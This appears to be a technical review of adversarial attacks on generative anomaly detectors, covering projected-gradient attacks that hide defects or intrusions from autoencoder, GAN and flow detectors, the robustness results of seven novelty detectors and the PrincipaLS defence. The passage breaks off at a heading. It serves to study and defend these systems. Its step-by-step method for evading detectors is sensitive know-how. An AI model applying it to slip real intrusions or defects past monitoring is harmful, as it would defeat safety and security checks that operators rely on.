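# Adversarial attacks on generative models used for anomaly detection

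## How generative models detect anomalies and what an attack changes

Anomaly detection means finding data that depart from an established pattern, such as a fraudulent card payment, a crack in a machined part or an intruder's traffic on a network. Anomalies are rare, hard to collect and so varied that no set of examples covers them all, so most methods learn from normal data alone. A central idea of the field, according to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020), is to model normal data and detect anomalies as deviations from that model.

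Formally, normal data follow a probability density p⁺(x), and an anomaly is any point x where p⁺(x) is at or below some small value τ. This definition assumes that normal data are concentrated in a small part of the space of possible inputs. In most applications p⁺ is unknown, so a detector instead computes an anomaly score A(x), which is higher for more anomalous inputs. The detector flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more anomalies go undetected. Engineers usually set a tolerable false alarm rate first and then try to reduce the number of missed anomalies.

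A generative detector scores an input using a model that has learned to reproduce normal data or to assign a likelihood to them. An adversarial attack deliberately makes a small change to the input that moves its score to the wrong side of the threshold without changing whether the input is actually anomalous. This can hide an anomaly or cause a false alarm. For example, an altered photograph of a cracked part can be scored as normal even though a person would still see the crack.

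### Four kinds of model

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder that compresses an input x into a short code z and a decoder that expands the code into a reproduction x̂. Training adjusts both networks until x̂ is close to x for normal data. Because the code is short, it keeps mainly the information needed to reproduce normal data, so the autoencoder should reproduce unfamiliar inputs poorly. However, Ruff and colleagues point out that such models sometimes reproduce anomalies well. A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single code with a probability distribution over codes. This makes it a generative model in the strict sense, because anyone can draw a random code and decode it into a new sample.

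A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two networks, but they do different jobs. The generator G turns a random vector z from the latent space, the space of internal codes, into a sample G(z). The discriminator D takes a sample and outputs the estimated probability that it came from the real data. GAN training sets them against each other over one quantity, which Di Mattia, Galeone and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on GANs for Anomaly Detection*, give as

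E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

The first average is over real data and the second is over random codes. Training updates D to increase the sum and G to decrease it. The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest and doesn't imply resistance to attack. After training on normal data, G produces a normal-looking sample from any code it receives. To detect anomalies, however, designers have to work around two limitations: a GAN doesn't assign a likelihood to an input, and the original design has no encoder to map an input back to its code. They have done so by searching the latent space, adding an encoder, or using the discriminator directly. Sabuhi, Bezemer and colleagues (2021) reviewed 128 papers in *Applications of Generative Adversarial Networks in Anomaly Detection* and found that most used the GAN to learn the distribution of the data, while fewer used it to generate extra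 training examples.

Normalizing flows do provide a likelihood. A flow is a chain of invertible layers that maps each input x to a latent point z = f(x) with the same number of dimensions, and the latent points follow a simple density p_Z, usually a Gaussian. Because f is invertible, the density of the input follows exactly:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Here J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x. The first term measures how typical the latent point is, and the second corrects for how far f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Although the density is exact, Ruff and colleagues note that flows often give anomalies a high likelihood. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that covers detection in particle physics, even perfect density estimation would not guarantee good performance.

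Diffusion models learn to undo noise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Generation with Diffusion Models*, describe a forward process in which each step k shrinks the data a little and adds Gaussian noise η:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) · xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ · η,

where βₖ is a small number fixed in advance. After enough steps only noise remains. A network learns to predict the added noise, and removing the prediction step by step leads from noise back to data. To reproduce a given input, a detector adds noise part of the way and then removes it. The noise wipes out detail, and a model that knows only normal data fills the detail back in as normal. *Deep Learning Advancements in Anomaly Detection* (2025) lists GANs, autoencoders and diffusion models as the usual basis of recent reconstruction detectors, and slow sampling as a weakness of diffusion. A newer relative, flow matching, learns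 a velocity field that carries noise to data. It had seen little systematic use in anomaly detection by October 2025, as *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) observes.

### Five kinds of score

The same model can yield different scores, and the attacker's task depends on the score at least as much as on the model.

| Score | Formula | Typical model |
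|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | A(x) = ‖x − x̂‖ | Autoencoder, diffusion model |
| Distance after a latent search | A(x) = ‖x − G(ẑ)‖, where ẑ is the code that a search finds to minimise ‖x − G(z)‖ | GAN without an encoder |
| Latent distance | A(x) = ‖E₁(x) − E₂(x̂)‖, where E₁ and E₂ are encoders | GAN with encoders |
| Discriminator output | A(x) = 1 − D(x) | GAN |
| Negative log-likelihood | A(x) = −log p(x) | Normalizing flow; approximately, VAE and diffusion model |

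Reconstruction error may be the sum of absolute differences between an input and its reproduction, the Euclidean distance between them, or a comparison of their features from a separate pretrained network. To hide an anomaly, an attacker has to reduce this error by changing the input, which also changes the reproduction.

A latent search replaces the encoder's single pass with an optimisation. AnoGAN, the first GAN detector, runs this search for every input and adds to its score a second term that compares the discriminator features of x and G(ẑ). The search is slow, but it also complicates attacks, because the attacker must predict where it will end up after the input has changed.

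The detector GANomaly scores an input by a latent distance, which compares the latent codes of the input and its reproduction rather than their pixels. Di Mattia and colleagues list as a drawback that this score can be high when the reproduction looks very much like the input, and low when it looks different. To hide an anomaly from such a detector, an attacker only has to make the two codes agree, even if the reproduction visibly differs from the input.

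A discriminator is in effect a classifier, so attacks on ordinary image classifiers work against its output with little change. Likelihood scores are not all computed the same way. *It's not a FAD* (2025), a study of flows for detecting unusual particle collisions, defines the canonical flow score as the negative log-likelihood of the latent point z alone. This score omits the stretching term and, for a standard Gaussian, equals half the squared length of z plus a constant. Diffusion models learn the gradient of the log-density rather than the density itself, so Liu and colleagues list the length of that gradient as another possible score.

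### The attacker's objective

All of these scores turn an input into a single number, and that is enough to write down one attack for all of them. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input and may not exceed a perturbation budget ε. In the form that Cao, Lin and Chen (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, use for detectors of many kinds, the problem is to

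maximise y · A(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

with y = 1 if the input is normal and y = −1 if it is anomalous. For a normal input the attacker drives the score up. For an anomaly the minus sign reverses the aim, and maximising −A means driving the score down.

The budget ε only has meaning together with a norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to each input value separately, so ε = 8/255 lets every colour value of every pixel change simultaneously by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Cao and colleagues assume that the perturbation is imperceptible and cannot alter the true status of the input. Without that assumption, the attack would be meaningless as a test, because an attacker could "hide" a defect by painting it over.

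The standard way to look for such a δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at x₀ = x and repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(y · ∇A(xₜ)) ].

The attacker first computes the score of the current input xₜ and its gradient ∇A(xₜ), which gives the direction and rate at which the score would change with each input value. Multiplying by y turns the gradient towards the attacker's goal. The sign function then keeps only the directions, so that each value moves up or down by the same step size α. Finally, the projection Π moves any value that is outside the budget back to the budget's edge and keeps pixels within the valid range from 0 to 1.

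Suppose one pixel of a defective part has the value 0.500, with ε = 0.030 and α = 0.010, and the score would rise if the pixel became brighter. The input is anomalous, so y = −1 and the step darkens the pixel to 0.490. Two more steps bring it to 0.470. A fourth would give 0.460, but that is 0.040 from the original value and exceeds ε, so the projection returns it to 0.470. Thousands of other pixels also change slightly at each step, and their effects on the score add up. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shortens the whole perturbation if it exceeds the budget.

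A successful PGD attack proves that a detector is vulnerable, but a failed one may only mean that the gradient was a poor guide. Khan and Krawczyk (2025) met this problem in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, where they attacked a detector that has no generative model. It compares patches of an image with a stored bank of normal patches and scores each by the distance to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour keeps switching as the image changes, which makes the gradient too noisy for PGD. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distance and used that network's gradient instead. On photographs of industrial products, 20 PGD steps at ε = 8/255 then reversed the detector's ranking of normal and anomalous images. Because a detector without a generative model fails in the same way, a generative detector's failure is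 weak evidence that its generative part is the cause.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers mostly measure the effect of an attack with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Sabuhi and colleagues found in 53% of the studies they reviewed. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every normal input scores higher than every anomaly. The standard AUROC is computed on clean inputs and the robust AUROC on attacked ones.

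Take two normal inputs with scores 1 and 2, and two anomalies with scores 3 and 4. They form four pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomaly has the higher score in all four, so the standard AUROC is 1. An attacker now lowers both anomalies by 2, to scores of 1 and 2. One of the four pairs is still in the right order, one is in the wrong order, and two are ties:

(1 + 0 + ½ + ½) / 4 = 0.5.

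If the attacker also raises the normal inputs' scores by 2, to 3 and 4, no pair remains in the right order and the AUROC is 0.

With a fixed threshold of 2.5, the detector separates the clean inputs perfectly. After the attack on the anomalies alone, it misses both of them. For a factory or a network operator this is complete failure, although an AUROC of 0.5 might suggest a partial one. The further drop in AUROC to 0 adds false alarms but no additional misses.

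The results of a one-sided attack, on only the normal or only the anomalous inputs, are therefore not directly comparable with those of a two-sided attack on both. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) tested each version against the same undefended autoencoder on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each of the ten classes in a collection served in turn as normal, with the others as anomalies, and the AUROC is the mean over the ten classes.

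| Inputs attacked | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.964 | 0.892 | 0.550 |
| Anomalies only | 0.939 | 0.788 | 0.332 |
| Normal inputs only | 0.167 | 0.284 | 0.111 |
| Both | 0.051 | 0.088 | 0.034 |

On the digits, this autoencoder would seem nearly robust if only anomalies were attacked, but attacking both normal digits and anomalies almost completely reverses their ranking. Normal digits are probably easier to attack because their reconstruction errors start near zero, so a modest increase lifts them past many anomalies, whereas the anomalies' large errors have to fall a long way. The CIFAR-10 results deserve less weight because the detector's AUROC was only 0.550 before the attack, barely better than chance.

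The threat determines which version is the fairer test. An intruder who wants to pass unnoticed usually controls only the anomalies. A saboteur who wants operators to switch off a troublesome alarm would attack normal inputs. The two-sided attack is a worst case that combines both, and few real attackers could carry it out.

Lo and colleagues also showed that their PGD attack was strongest when it targeted the detector's exact score. At every step, this version recomputes the error between the attacked image and its reproduction, as the detector will, and it reduced the AUROC on the digits to 0.051. Comparing the reproduction with the original clean image instead gave an AUROC of 0.106, and attacking the distance between the attacked and clean codes gave 0.773. A detector can thus appear robust because the attacker optimised a quantity related to its score instead of the score itself.

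### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole detector, including its weights, and can compute the gradient that PGD needs. In Khan and Krawczyk's definition, this attacker also knows whether the input is truly normal or anomalous, which is needed to set y in the objective. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also designs the objective around the particular defence in place.

A black-box attacker has only the detector's outputs or a substitute model. An attacker with a substitute computes white-box perturbations on it and applies them to the target detector. Success then depends on transfer, the degree to which a perturbation made for one detector works against another.

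Lo and colleagues tested whether an attack built on a substitute model would work against the plain autoencoder. The substitute was GPND, an autoencoder with two added discriminators, and the attack was a variant of PGD that adds momentum to the steps and usually transfers better. With full access to the target, the attack lowered the AUROC to 0.022 on the digits and 0.047 on the clothing pictures. Through the substitute, it lowered the AUROC to 0.790 and 0.562. The attack was weaker through the substitute even though all the detectors had the same encoder and decoder layout, which favored the attacker. Much of the damage in the white-box case must therefore have come from features specific to the one trained network.

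Attacks can transfer far more effectively. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites an early result by Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid on classifiers that distinguish generated images from photographs. Using only a substitute classifier, their attack cut a detector's AUROC from 0.95 to 0.22.

A perturbation that transfers between detectors is more direct evidence of a shared weakness than successful white-box attacks on each. Two detectors can fail under white-box attack for unrelated reasons, but a perturbation that works on both exploits something they have in common. This inference holds only if the perturbation does more harm than random noise of similar size, which may slightly degrade any detector. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) includes this control for detectors of diffusion-generated images.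 Gaussian noise bounded by the largest perturbation budget, 8/255, lowered detection performance but often failed to disable the detectors, while the transferred perturbations did more damage.

### The attack on autoencoders

*Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (Goodge, Hooi and colleagues, IJCAI 2020) is the starting point for much of the later work. Its data came from a cyber-physical testbed, a working installation with sensors and controls, and the anomalies were the intervals when operators had staged physical attacks on it. The hypothetical adversary tries to disguise these anomalies as normal operation by changing the sensor readings slightly so that the autoencoder's reconstruction error falls. In the notation above, this is the y = −1 half of the objective, with A(x) = ‖x − x̂‖. The autoencoder proved vulnerable, especially when the perturbation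 followed the gradient. For comparison, the study included a cruder attack that tried random changes and kept those that lowered the error.

Before Goodge and colleagues deceived such detectors, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) had concealed attacks from autoencoders and two other kinds of network on a real industrial testbed, as described in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. Goodge and colleagues added a defence, the Approximate Projection Autoencoder (APAE), and a geometrical explanation of why the attack works.

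Let M be the set of all outputs that the decoder can produce. Imagine a perfect autoencoder that reproduces every input as the nearest point of M, so that the reconstruction error is the distance from the input to M. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by a distance ε would change this error by at most ε. A real encoder doesn't guarantee this, because it computes a code in a single pass, and that code may lead to a point of M far from the nearest one. A slight change in the input can make the reproduction jump, and the attacker exploits these jumps. APAE therefore runs a latent search at test time, using gradient descent from the encoder's code to look for a better reproduction. It also rescales the error of each feature, so that features the autoencoder always reproduces badly do not dominate the score.

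Even for the perfect autoencoder, the bound gives less protection than it seems to when the budget applies to each pixel. A 32 by 32 greyscale image has 1,024 values. If each can move by 25/255, the budget that Lo and colleagues used for digits, the whole image can move by a Euclidean distance of about 3.1. Whether a change of that size in the error matters depends on the gap between the errors of normal and anomalous inputs.

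In the two-sided test on the digits, Lo and colleagues' version of APAE reached a robust AUROC of 0.104, against 0.051 for the undefended autoencoder. They attribute APAE's promising earlier results partly to an evaluation that perturbed only anomalies. They also dispute Goodge and colleagues' view that adversarial training, or training a model on attacked inputs, is unusable when no anomalies are available for training, because a developer can attack the normal inputs instead. Training on attacked normal inputs raised the robust AUROC on the digits from 0.051 to 0.357 under the two-sided attack. Under the attack on anomalies alone, the same training lowered it from 0.939 to 0.753, which Lo and colleagues attribute to overfitting on attacked normal data.

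## Seven novelty detectors, with and without GAN training, under the same attack

Lo and colleagues attacked seven detectors: the plain autoencoder from the comparisons above, a VAE, and five models from earlier research (AAE, ALOCC, GPND, ARAE and Puzzle-AE). Four of the seven use GAN training. All seven had the same encoder and decoder layout and faced the same attack, so the results come close to a controlled test of whether GAN training makes a reconstruction-based detector easier or harder to fool. The study first appeared in 2021 with six detectors. A 2022 revision, published in a journal in 2023, added Puzzle-AE and two more image datasets.

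### What GAN training adds to each detector

An adversarial autoencoder (AAE) applies GAN training to the latent codes. Its discriminator receives either a random draw from a standard Gaussian or the code of a training image, and learns to tell them apart. The encoder learns to produce codes that the discriminator classifies as Gaussian draws. A VAE has the same aim but replaces the discriminator with a penalty that grows as the codes depart from a Gaussian. Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018) write in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders* that one advantage of GAN training here is that it encourages the encoder to match the whole Gaussian distribution and not just its peaks.

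Their own detector, GPND, starts from an AAE and adds a second discriminator, which compares real images with those the decoder makes from random codes. Without it, the decoder learns only from pixel-by-pixel errors, which tend to produce blurry pictures. GPND also has its own anomaly score. It finds the input's reproduction on the surface formed by all possible decoder outputs, then multiplies the probability of the position along that surface by the probability of the input's distance from it. A low product indicates an anomaly.

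*Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection* (Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ALOCC. It uses an autoencoder R instead of a random generator. R learns to restore normal images with added Gaussian noise, while a discriminator D learns to distinguish original images from restored ones. R is trained both to fool D and to stay close to the original pixels. After training, R restores normal images well and distorts anomalies, so D separates the two groups better when given R(x) than when given x. ALOCC's own score is based on D(R(x)), not on the reconstruction error.

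*Puzzle-AE* (Salehi, Eftekhar and colleagues, 2020) cuts each image into four parts, shuffles them, and blackens one part or removes its colour. A network then has to restore the original picture. GAN training sharpens the result by making the discriminator's internal features match, on average, between restored and real pictures. Puzzle-AE also uses adversarial training with a single-step attack, because the network could otherwise solve the puzzles by matching edges without learning what normal objects look like.

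*ARAE* (Salehi, Arya and colleagues, 2020) describes an autoencoder with no discriminator. During training, PGD changes each image slightly to move its latent code as far as possible from the original. The autoencoder then learns to reproduce the clean image from the changed one and to keep the two codes close together. The main purpose was better detection on clean data, because a network that ignores small irrelevant changes should have to rely on features specific to normal images.

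### One backbone and one attack

The shared encoder has four convolutional layers and halves the image's height and width after each of the first three, so a 32 by 32 image becomes a 4 by 4 grid. If the number of channels starts at 64 and doubles at each later layer, each grid position holds 512 numbers and the whole code holds 8,192, eight times the number of pixels in a greyscale image. The code would then not be a bottleneck in the ordinary sense, and the detectors would reproduce anomalies badly mainly because they had trained only on normal images.

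For each choice of normal class, half of the test images were normal and half were anomalies, drawn equally from the other nine classes. Lo and colleagues ran five iterations of the two-sided PGD attack on reconstruction error described earlier. The ℓ∞ budget was 25/255 for MNIST, 16/255 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Because the budgets differ, the drops in performance can be compared between detectors but not between datasets.

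On the plain autoencoder, PGD with several iterations was much stronger than the single-step version of the attack, lowering the AUROC on MNIST to 0.051 rather than 0.350. In the supplement, Lo and colleagues varied the number of iterations and found no obvious gain in strength from adding more. A larger perturbation budget did strengthen the attack, and with no limit on the perturbation the AUROC fell to 0. They ran these checks on the plain autoencoder, with and without defences, so it is less certain that five iterations were enough for the other six detectors.

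### How the detectors fared

The table gives the AUROC that Lo and colleagues measured before and after the PGD attack, without any added defence.

| Detector | What GAN training acts on | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | – | 0.964 → 0.051 | 0.892 → 0.088 | 0.550 → 0.034 |
| VAE | – | 0.979 → 0.087 | 0.914 → 0.223 | 0.552 → 0.073 |
| ARAE | – | 0.965 → 0.133 | 0.901 → 0.262 | 0.578 → 0.087 |
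| AAE | Codes | 0.973 → 0.056 | 0.912 → 0.152 | 0.555 → 0.051 |
| ALOCC | Restored images | 0.961 → 0.141 | 0.901 → 0.177 | 0.551 → 0.037 |
| GPND | Codes and generated images | 0.946 → 0.128 | 0.915 → 0.177 | 0.559 → 0.027 |
| Puzzle-AE | Restored images | 0.967 → 0.295 | 0.911 → 0.438 | 0.544 → 0.141 |

Every attacked AUROC is below 0.5, so in all 21 cases the attacked normal images usually scored higher than the attacked anomalies. GAN training did not prevent this, and its effect on the size of the drop was small and inconsistent. The cleanest comparison is between AAE and the VAE, which both push the codes towards a Gaussian by different means. The VAE, which has no GAN training, did slightly better under attack on all three collections. Adding an image discriminator to AAE, as GPND does, coincided with a higher attacked AUROC on the digits and clothing but a lower one on CIFAR-10. ALOCC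 kept somewhat more AUROC than the plain autoencoder on the digits and clothing, but it also trains on noisy images, which could explain the difference. The results have no error bars, so gaps of a few hundredths may be chance.

The damage was also uneven across digits, which the averages don't show. With the digit 1 as the normal class, the plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.463 on MNIST under attack, while the mean for the other nine digits was about 0.005. For GPND the corresponding values were 0.757 and 0.058, so more than half of its average under attack comes from a single digit. A network trained only on thin strokes probably reproduces all other digits so badly that the attack cannot close the gap between them and the 1s.

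Puzzle-AE held up best on every dataset, and ARAE came second on two of the three. Both already include adversarial training, which is a more likely cause than GAN training because ARAE doesn't use GAN training. The results of adding PGD-based adversarial training to each detector support this explanation. On MNIST, it helped the plain autoencoder considerably, as noted earlier, but raised Puzzle-AE's AUROC under attack only from 0.295 to 0.319, which suggests Puzzle-AE already had most of the benefit. ARAE rose from 0.133 to 0.341. Its original training defends against attacks on the latent code, which are a poor substitute for attacks on the score, as the earlier comparison of attack objectives showed.

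ARAE had looked much more robust when its designers, Salehi and colleagues, tested it. With the digit 8 as the normal class and a budget of 0.1, they measured an AUROC of 0.76, but they perturbed only the normal images. Lo and colleagues perturbed both normal and anomalous images with almost the same budget (25/255, or about 0.098) and measured 0.000 for the same digit. Part of the difference may come from the networks, since the original ARAE used fully connected layers for the digits and Lo and colleagues' version used convolutions.

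Another attack in the study changes only a one-pixel-wide frame around the edge of the image, which covers 124 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. With a budget of 160/255 per pixel, it lowered the plain autoencoder's AUROC on MNIST to 0.014, below the result of the ordinary PGD attack. The frame is easy to see, but it leaves the digit almost untouched.

The clean average on CIFAR-10 was low, but results varied widely with the class treated as normal. The plain autoencoder's clean AUROC ranged from 0.311 to 0.728, so for some classes it ranked most anomalies below normal images even without an attack. Its score probably depends more on how easily an image can be reproduced than on what the image shows.

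Clean scores were also low on two more realistic datasets in the revised study. On MVTec-AD, which contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects, an attack with a budget of only 2/255 lowered the plain autoencoder's AUROC from 0.667 to 0.032. On ShanghaiTech, a surveillance video dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.523 to 0.034 with a budget of 8/255. Lo and colleagues shrank all images to 32 by 32 pixels, which must have erased many small defects and helps to explain the low clean scores.

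### Scores that the attack did not target

The shared backbone isolates the effect of training, but it also removes features that made some of the detectors effective. Puzzle-AE originally used a U-Net, an encoder–decoder network with shortcuts that carry fine detail past the latent code. With the U-Net, Salehi and colleagues reached a mean AUROC of 0.725 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.544 for the version that Lo and colleagues attacked. Their attack therefore provides little evidence about the robustness of the original.

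A more serious limit is that Lo and colleagues formulated every attack as an attack on reconstruction error. The autoencoder, the VAE and ARAE normally use that error to detect anomalies, but ALOCC is meant to use its discriminator's output, which isn't part of the error. The drop from 0.961 to 0.141 therefore shows that training against a discriminator didn't make R's reconstructions robust. How D(R(x)) would respond to an attack that follows the gradient through both networks remains untested here.

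GPND is an intermediate case. Its original score multiplies two factors. The first is the probability of the image's distance from the decoder's surface, which depends on reconstruction error, so an attacker who makes an anomaly easier to reproduce also raises this factor. The second depends on where the latent code lies. An attack on reconstruction error doesn't control the second factor and might move the code to an improbable place, so a proper test would attack the product of the two. The score also matters on clean data. In the tests by Pidhorskyi and colleagues, GPND outperformed a plain autoencoder on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.980 against 0.928 when half of the test images were anomalies. In the seven-detector comparison, it scored slightly lower than the autoencoder, with 0.946 against 0.964.

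Puzzle-AE's original score poses a different difficulty for the attacker. On simple datasets such as MNIST, the score is the largest of 23 normalised errors, one for each way of shuffling the image's four parts. A single perturbation would have to lower all the large errors at once to hide an anomaly, but would have to raise only one to cause a false alarm.

### Perturbations made on GPND

Lo and colleagues' transfer test, described earlier, is directly relevant to whether GAN-trained and other autoencoders share a weakness, because it used perturbations generated with GPND to attack the plain autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, the transferred perturbations lowered the AUROC from 0.550 to 0.227, and the same attack with full access to the autoencoder lowered it to 0.018. The transferred perturbations caused about 18% of the full-access drop on the digits, 39% on the clothing and 61% on CIFAR-10.

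The study has no control with random noise of the same size, so noise could explain some of the damage on the digits. Noise is a poor explanation for the AUROC of 0.227 on CIFAR-10, which means that most pairs of a normal image and an anomaly were in the wrong order. Random noise would add a similar error to both and leave their order roughly as it was. The attack on GPND may add fine texture to normal images and smooth it out of anomalies. Convolutional autoencoders generally reproduce smooth images more easily, so the same changes would shift the error of many such networks in the same direction, whether or not they had GAN training.

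Lo and colleagues tested transfer in only one direction, between two networks with the same layout, so the result may not extend to detectors with different architectures. They also found that adversarial training made the transferred attack more effective. On MNIST, the adversarially trained autoencoder fell to 0.691, while the undefended one fell to 0.790. They note that researchers have observed the same pattern in image classifiers.

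### The PrincipaLS defence

Lo and colleagues designed a defence that works on the latent code and fits all seven detectors. They called it PLS in the first version of the study and PrincipaLS, for "principal latent space", in the revision. The defence relies on the fact that a detector only has to reproduce normal data, while a classifier needs a rich code to tell many classes apart. In their slides, they also note that autoencoders tend to reproduce anomalies too well. Drastically reducing the code can therefore both remove perturbations and improve detection.

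The reduction uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most and describes each data point by its position along those directions. Let Z be the latent code, arranged as a table with one row for each of the 16 grid positions and one column for each channel. PrincipaLS processes it in four steps:

1. The first projection replaces each row by a single number, its position along one learned direction u. In symbols, Z₁ = (Z − μ)u, where μ is a learned average row. This leaves 16 numbers.
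2. The second projection treats these 16 numbers as a small map and describes it by its positions along eight learned patterns. This leaves eight numbers.
3. The inverse of the second projection rebuilds a map of 16 numbers from the eight patterns.
4. The inverse of the first projection turns each number back into a full row by multiplying it by u and adding μ. The decoder receives the result, Z′.

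A small example shows which perturbations the first projection removes. Suppose a row has two channels, with values (3, 4), the learned direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the average row is zero. The row's position along the direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If an attacker moves the row at right angles to the direction, to (3.8, 3.4), the position is still 5 and the projection removes the perturbation. If the attacker moves it along the direction, to (3.6, 4.8), the position becomes 6 and the whole change remains. PrincipaLS thus leaves the attacker very few directions to use, but it doesn't remove perturbations along them.

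During training, the network learns the directions and averages by mixing a small share of each batch's principal components into the stored ones after that batch. At test time the stored components are fixed, so an attacked input cannot alter them. PrincipaLS also uses adversarial training on attacked normal images, which gives the detector some protection in the directions that remain.

In the first version of the study, adding the first projection to adversarial training raised the plain autoencoder's AUROC on MNIST under PGD from 0.357 to 0.566, and the second projection raised it further to 0.678. Keeping 64 directions instead of one in the first projection lowered the AUROC to 0.557 because more of the perturbation got through. The revised study reports 0.706 for the complete defence. The next table compares adversarial training alone with PrincipaLS for all seven detectors, also under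 PGD.

| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.357 → 0.706 | 0.368 → 0.613 | 0.145 → 0.246 |
| VAE | 0.521 → 0.739 | 0.538 → 0.604 | 0.177 → 0.247 |
| ARAE | 0.341 → 0.695 | 0.420 → 0.599 | 0.157 → 0.245 |
| AAE | 0.427 → 0.608 | 0.512 → 0.599 | 0.195 → 0.252 |
| ALOCC | 0.312 → 0.693 | 0.367 → 0.612 | 0.146 → 0.244 |
| GPND | 0.582 → 0.741 | 0.539 → 0.626 | 0.182 → 0.242 |
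| Puzzle-AE | 0.319 → 0.599 | 0.463 → 0.629 | 0.167 → 0.248 |

With PrincipaLS, the detectors perform almost identically on the clothing and photographs. The code that reaches the decoder then depends on only eight numbers, and the original training method, with or without a discriminator, makes little difference. When the normal class was the digit 2, the autoencoder without PrincipaLS reproduced the shapes of attacked anomalies fairly well. With PrincipaLS, it turned every input into a 2, so attacked anomalies kept a large reconstruction error.

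The defense does little harm on clean data. The plain autoencoder's clean AUROC rose slightly on the first three datasets but fell from 0.667 to 0.638 on MVTec-AD and from 0.523 to 0.498 on ShanghaiTech. Detection ran about 13% slower, compared with 78% slower for APAE with its latent search.

Even so, the defended detectors would be hard to use under attack. On CIFAR-10, the plain autoencoder's AUROC is only 0.246, so the attacker still reverses most of the ranking. The digit results are also less reassuring at a fixed threshold. When Lo and colleagues set the threshold so that the defended autoencoder classified 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 17% of the other group on clean data and 80% under attack. With adversarial training alone, the error under attack was 91%.

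The evidence for PrincipaLS came only from its inventors, Lo and colleagues, until other researchers retested it in work on industrial defects. The inventors tried two adaptive attacks, each of which adds a term to the usual objective. One searches for perturbed codes that the projections leave nearly unchanged, and the other pushes the projected code as far as possible from that of the clean image. Both attacks became weaker as the extra term was weighted more heavily, so the ordinary PGD attack remained the strongest. Lo and colleagues conclude that the defence is not easy to break even with full knowledge of it.

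That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The ordinary attack already follows the gradient of the exact score through both projections, and an extra term may divert it from its goal. The failure of two such terms doesn't rule out a better search, such as one that starts from many random points. The basic checks are stronger evidence that the gradient is usable, because several iterations did more harm than one and full access did more harm than transfer. The quality of the gradient matters a great deal, since the AUROC on MNIST was 0.816 instead of 0.706 when Lo and colleagues attacked PrincipaLS through a separate network trained to imitate the projections.

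## Detectors that use a GAN's latent space, by search or by encoder

The seven detectors in the previous comparison all compute an input's code in a single pass through an encoder. AnoGAN instead searches the latent space for one, and its successors add an encoder to avoid the computation a search requires. The choice also affects security, because a perfect search would strictly limit how far a small perturbation can move the score, whereas an encoder can let the score move much further.

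### AnoGAN's latent search

Schlegl, Seeböck and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Generative Adversarial Networks to Guide Marker Discovery*, developed AnoGAN to find signs of disease in scans of the retina. They trained a GAN on one million patches of 64 by 64 pixels from 270 scans of healthy subjects. To find the code of a new patch, AnoGAN starts from a random code and corrects it gradually:

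1. It draws a random code z and generates the patch G(z).
2. It computes a loss that measures how much G(z) differs from the patch x under examination.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to z and moves z a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
4. It repeats this for 500 steps. The loss at the final code ẑ is the anomaly score.

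The score has two parts:

A(x) = (1 − λ) · Σ|x − G(ẑ)| + λ · Σ|f(x) − f(G(ẑ))|.

The image residual, Σ|x − G(ẑ)|, adds up the differences between corresponding pixels. The other sum compares the activations f of an intermediate layer of the discriminator, which is used here to extract image features, not to classify the patch as real or generated. Schlegl and colleagues set λ to 0.1 after earlier experiments on photographs of faces.

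The test set had 8,192 patches from 10 healthy and 10 diseased cases, and a patch counted as anomalous if it contained any retinal fluid. AnoGAN reached an AUROC of 0.89. A version that replaced the feature comparison with the discriminator's output on G(z) reached 0.88, and Schlegl and colleagues conclude that the image residual alone guides the search well. An autoencoder with GAN training, scored the same way, reached only 0.73 because it tended to reproduce anomalous patches too.

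### Encoders in place of the search

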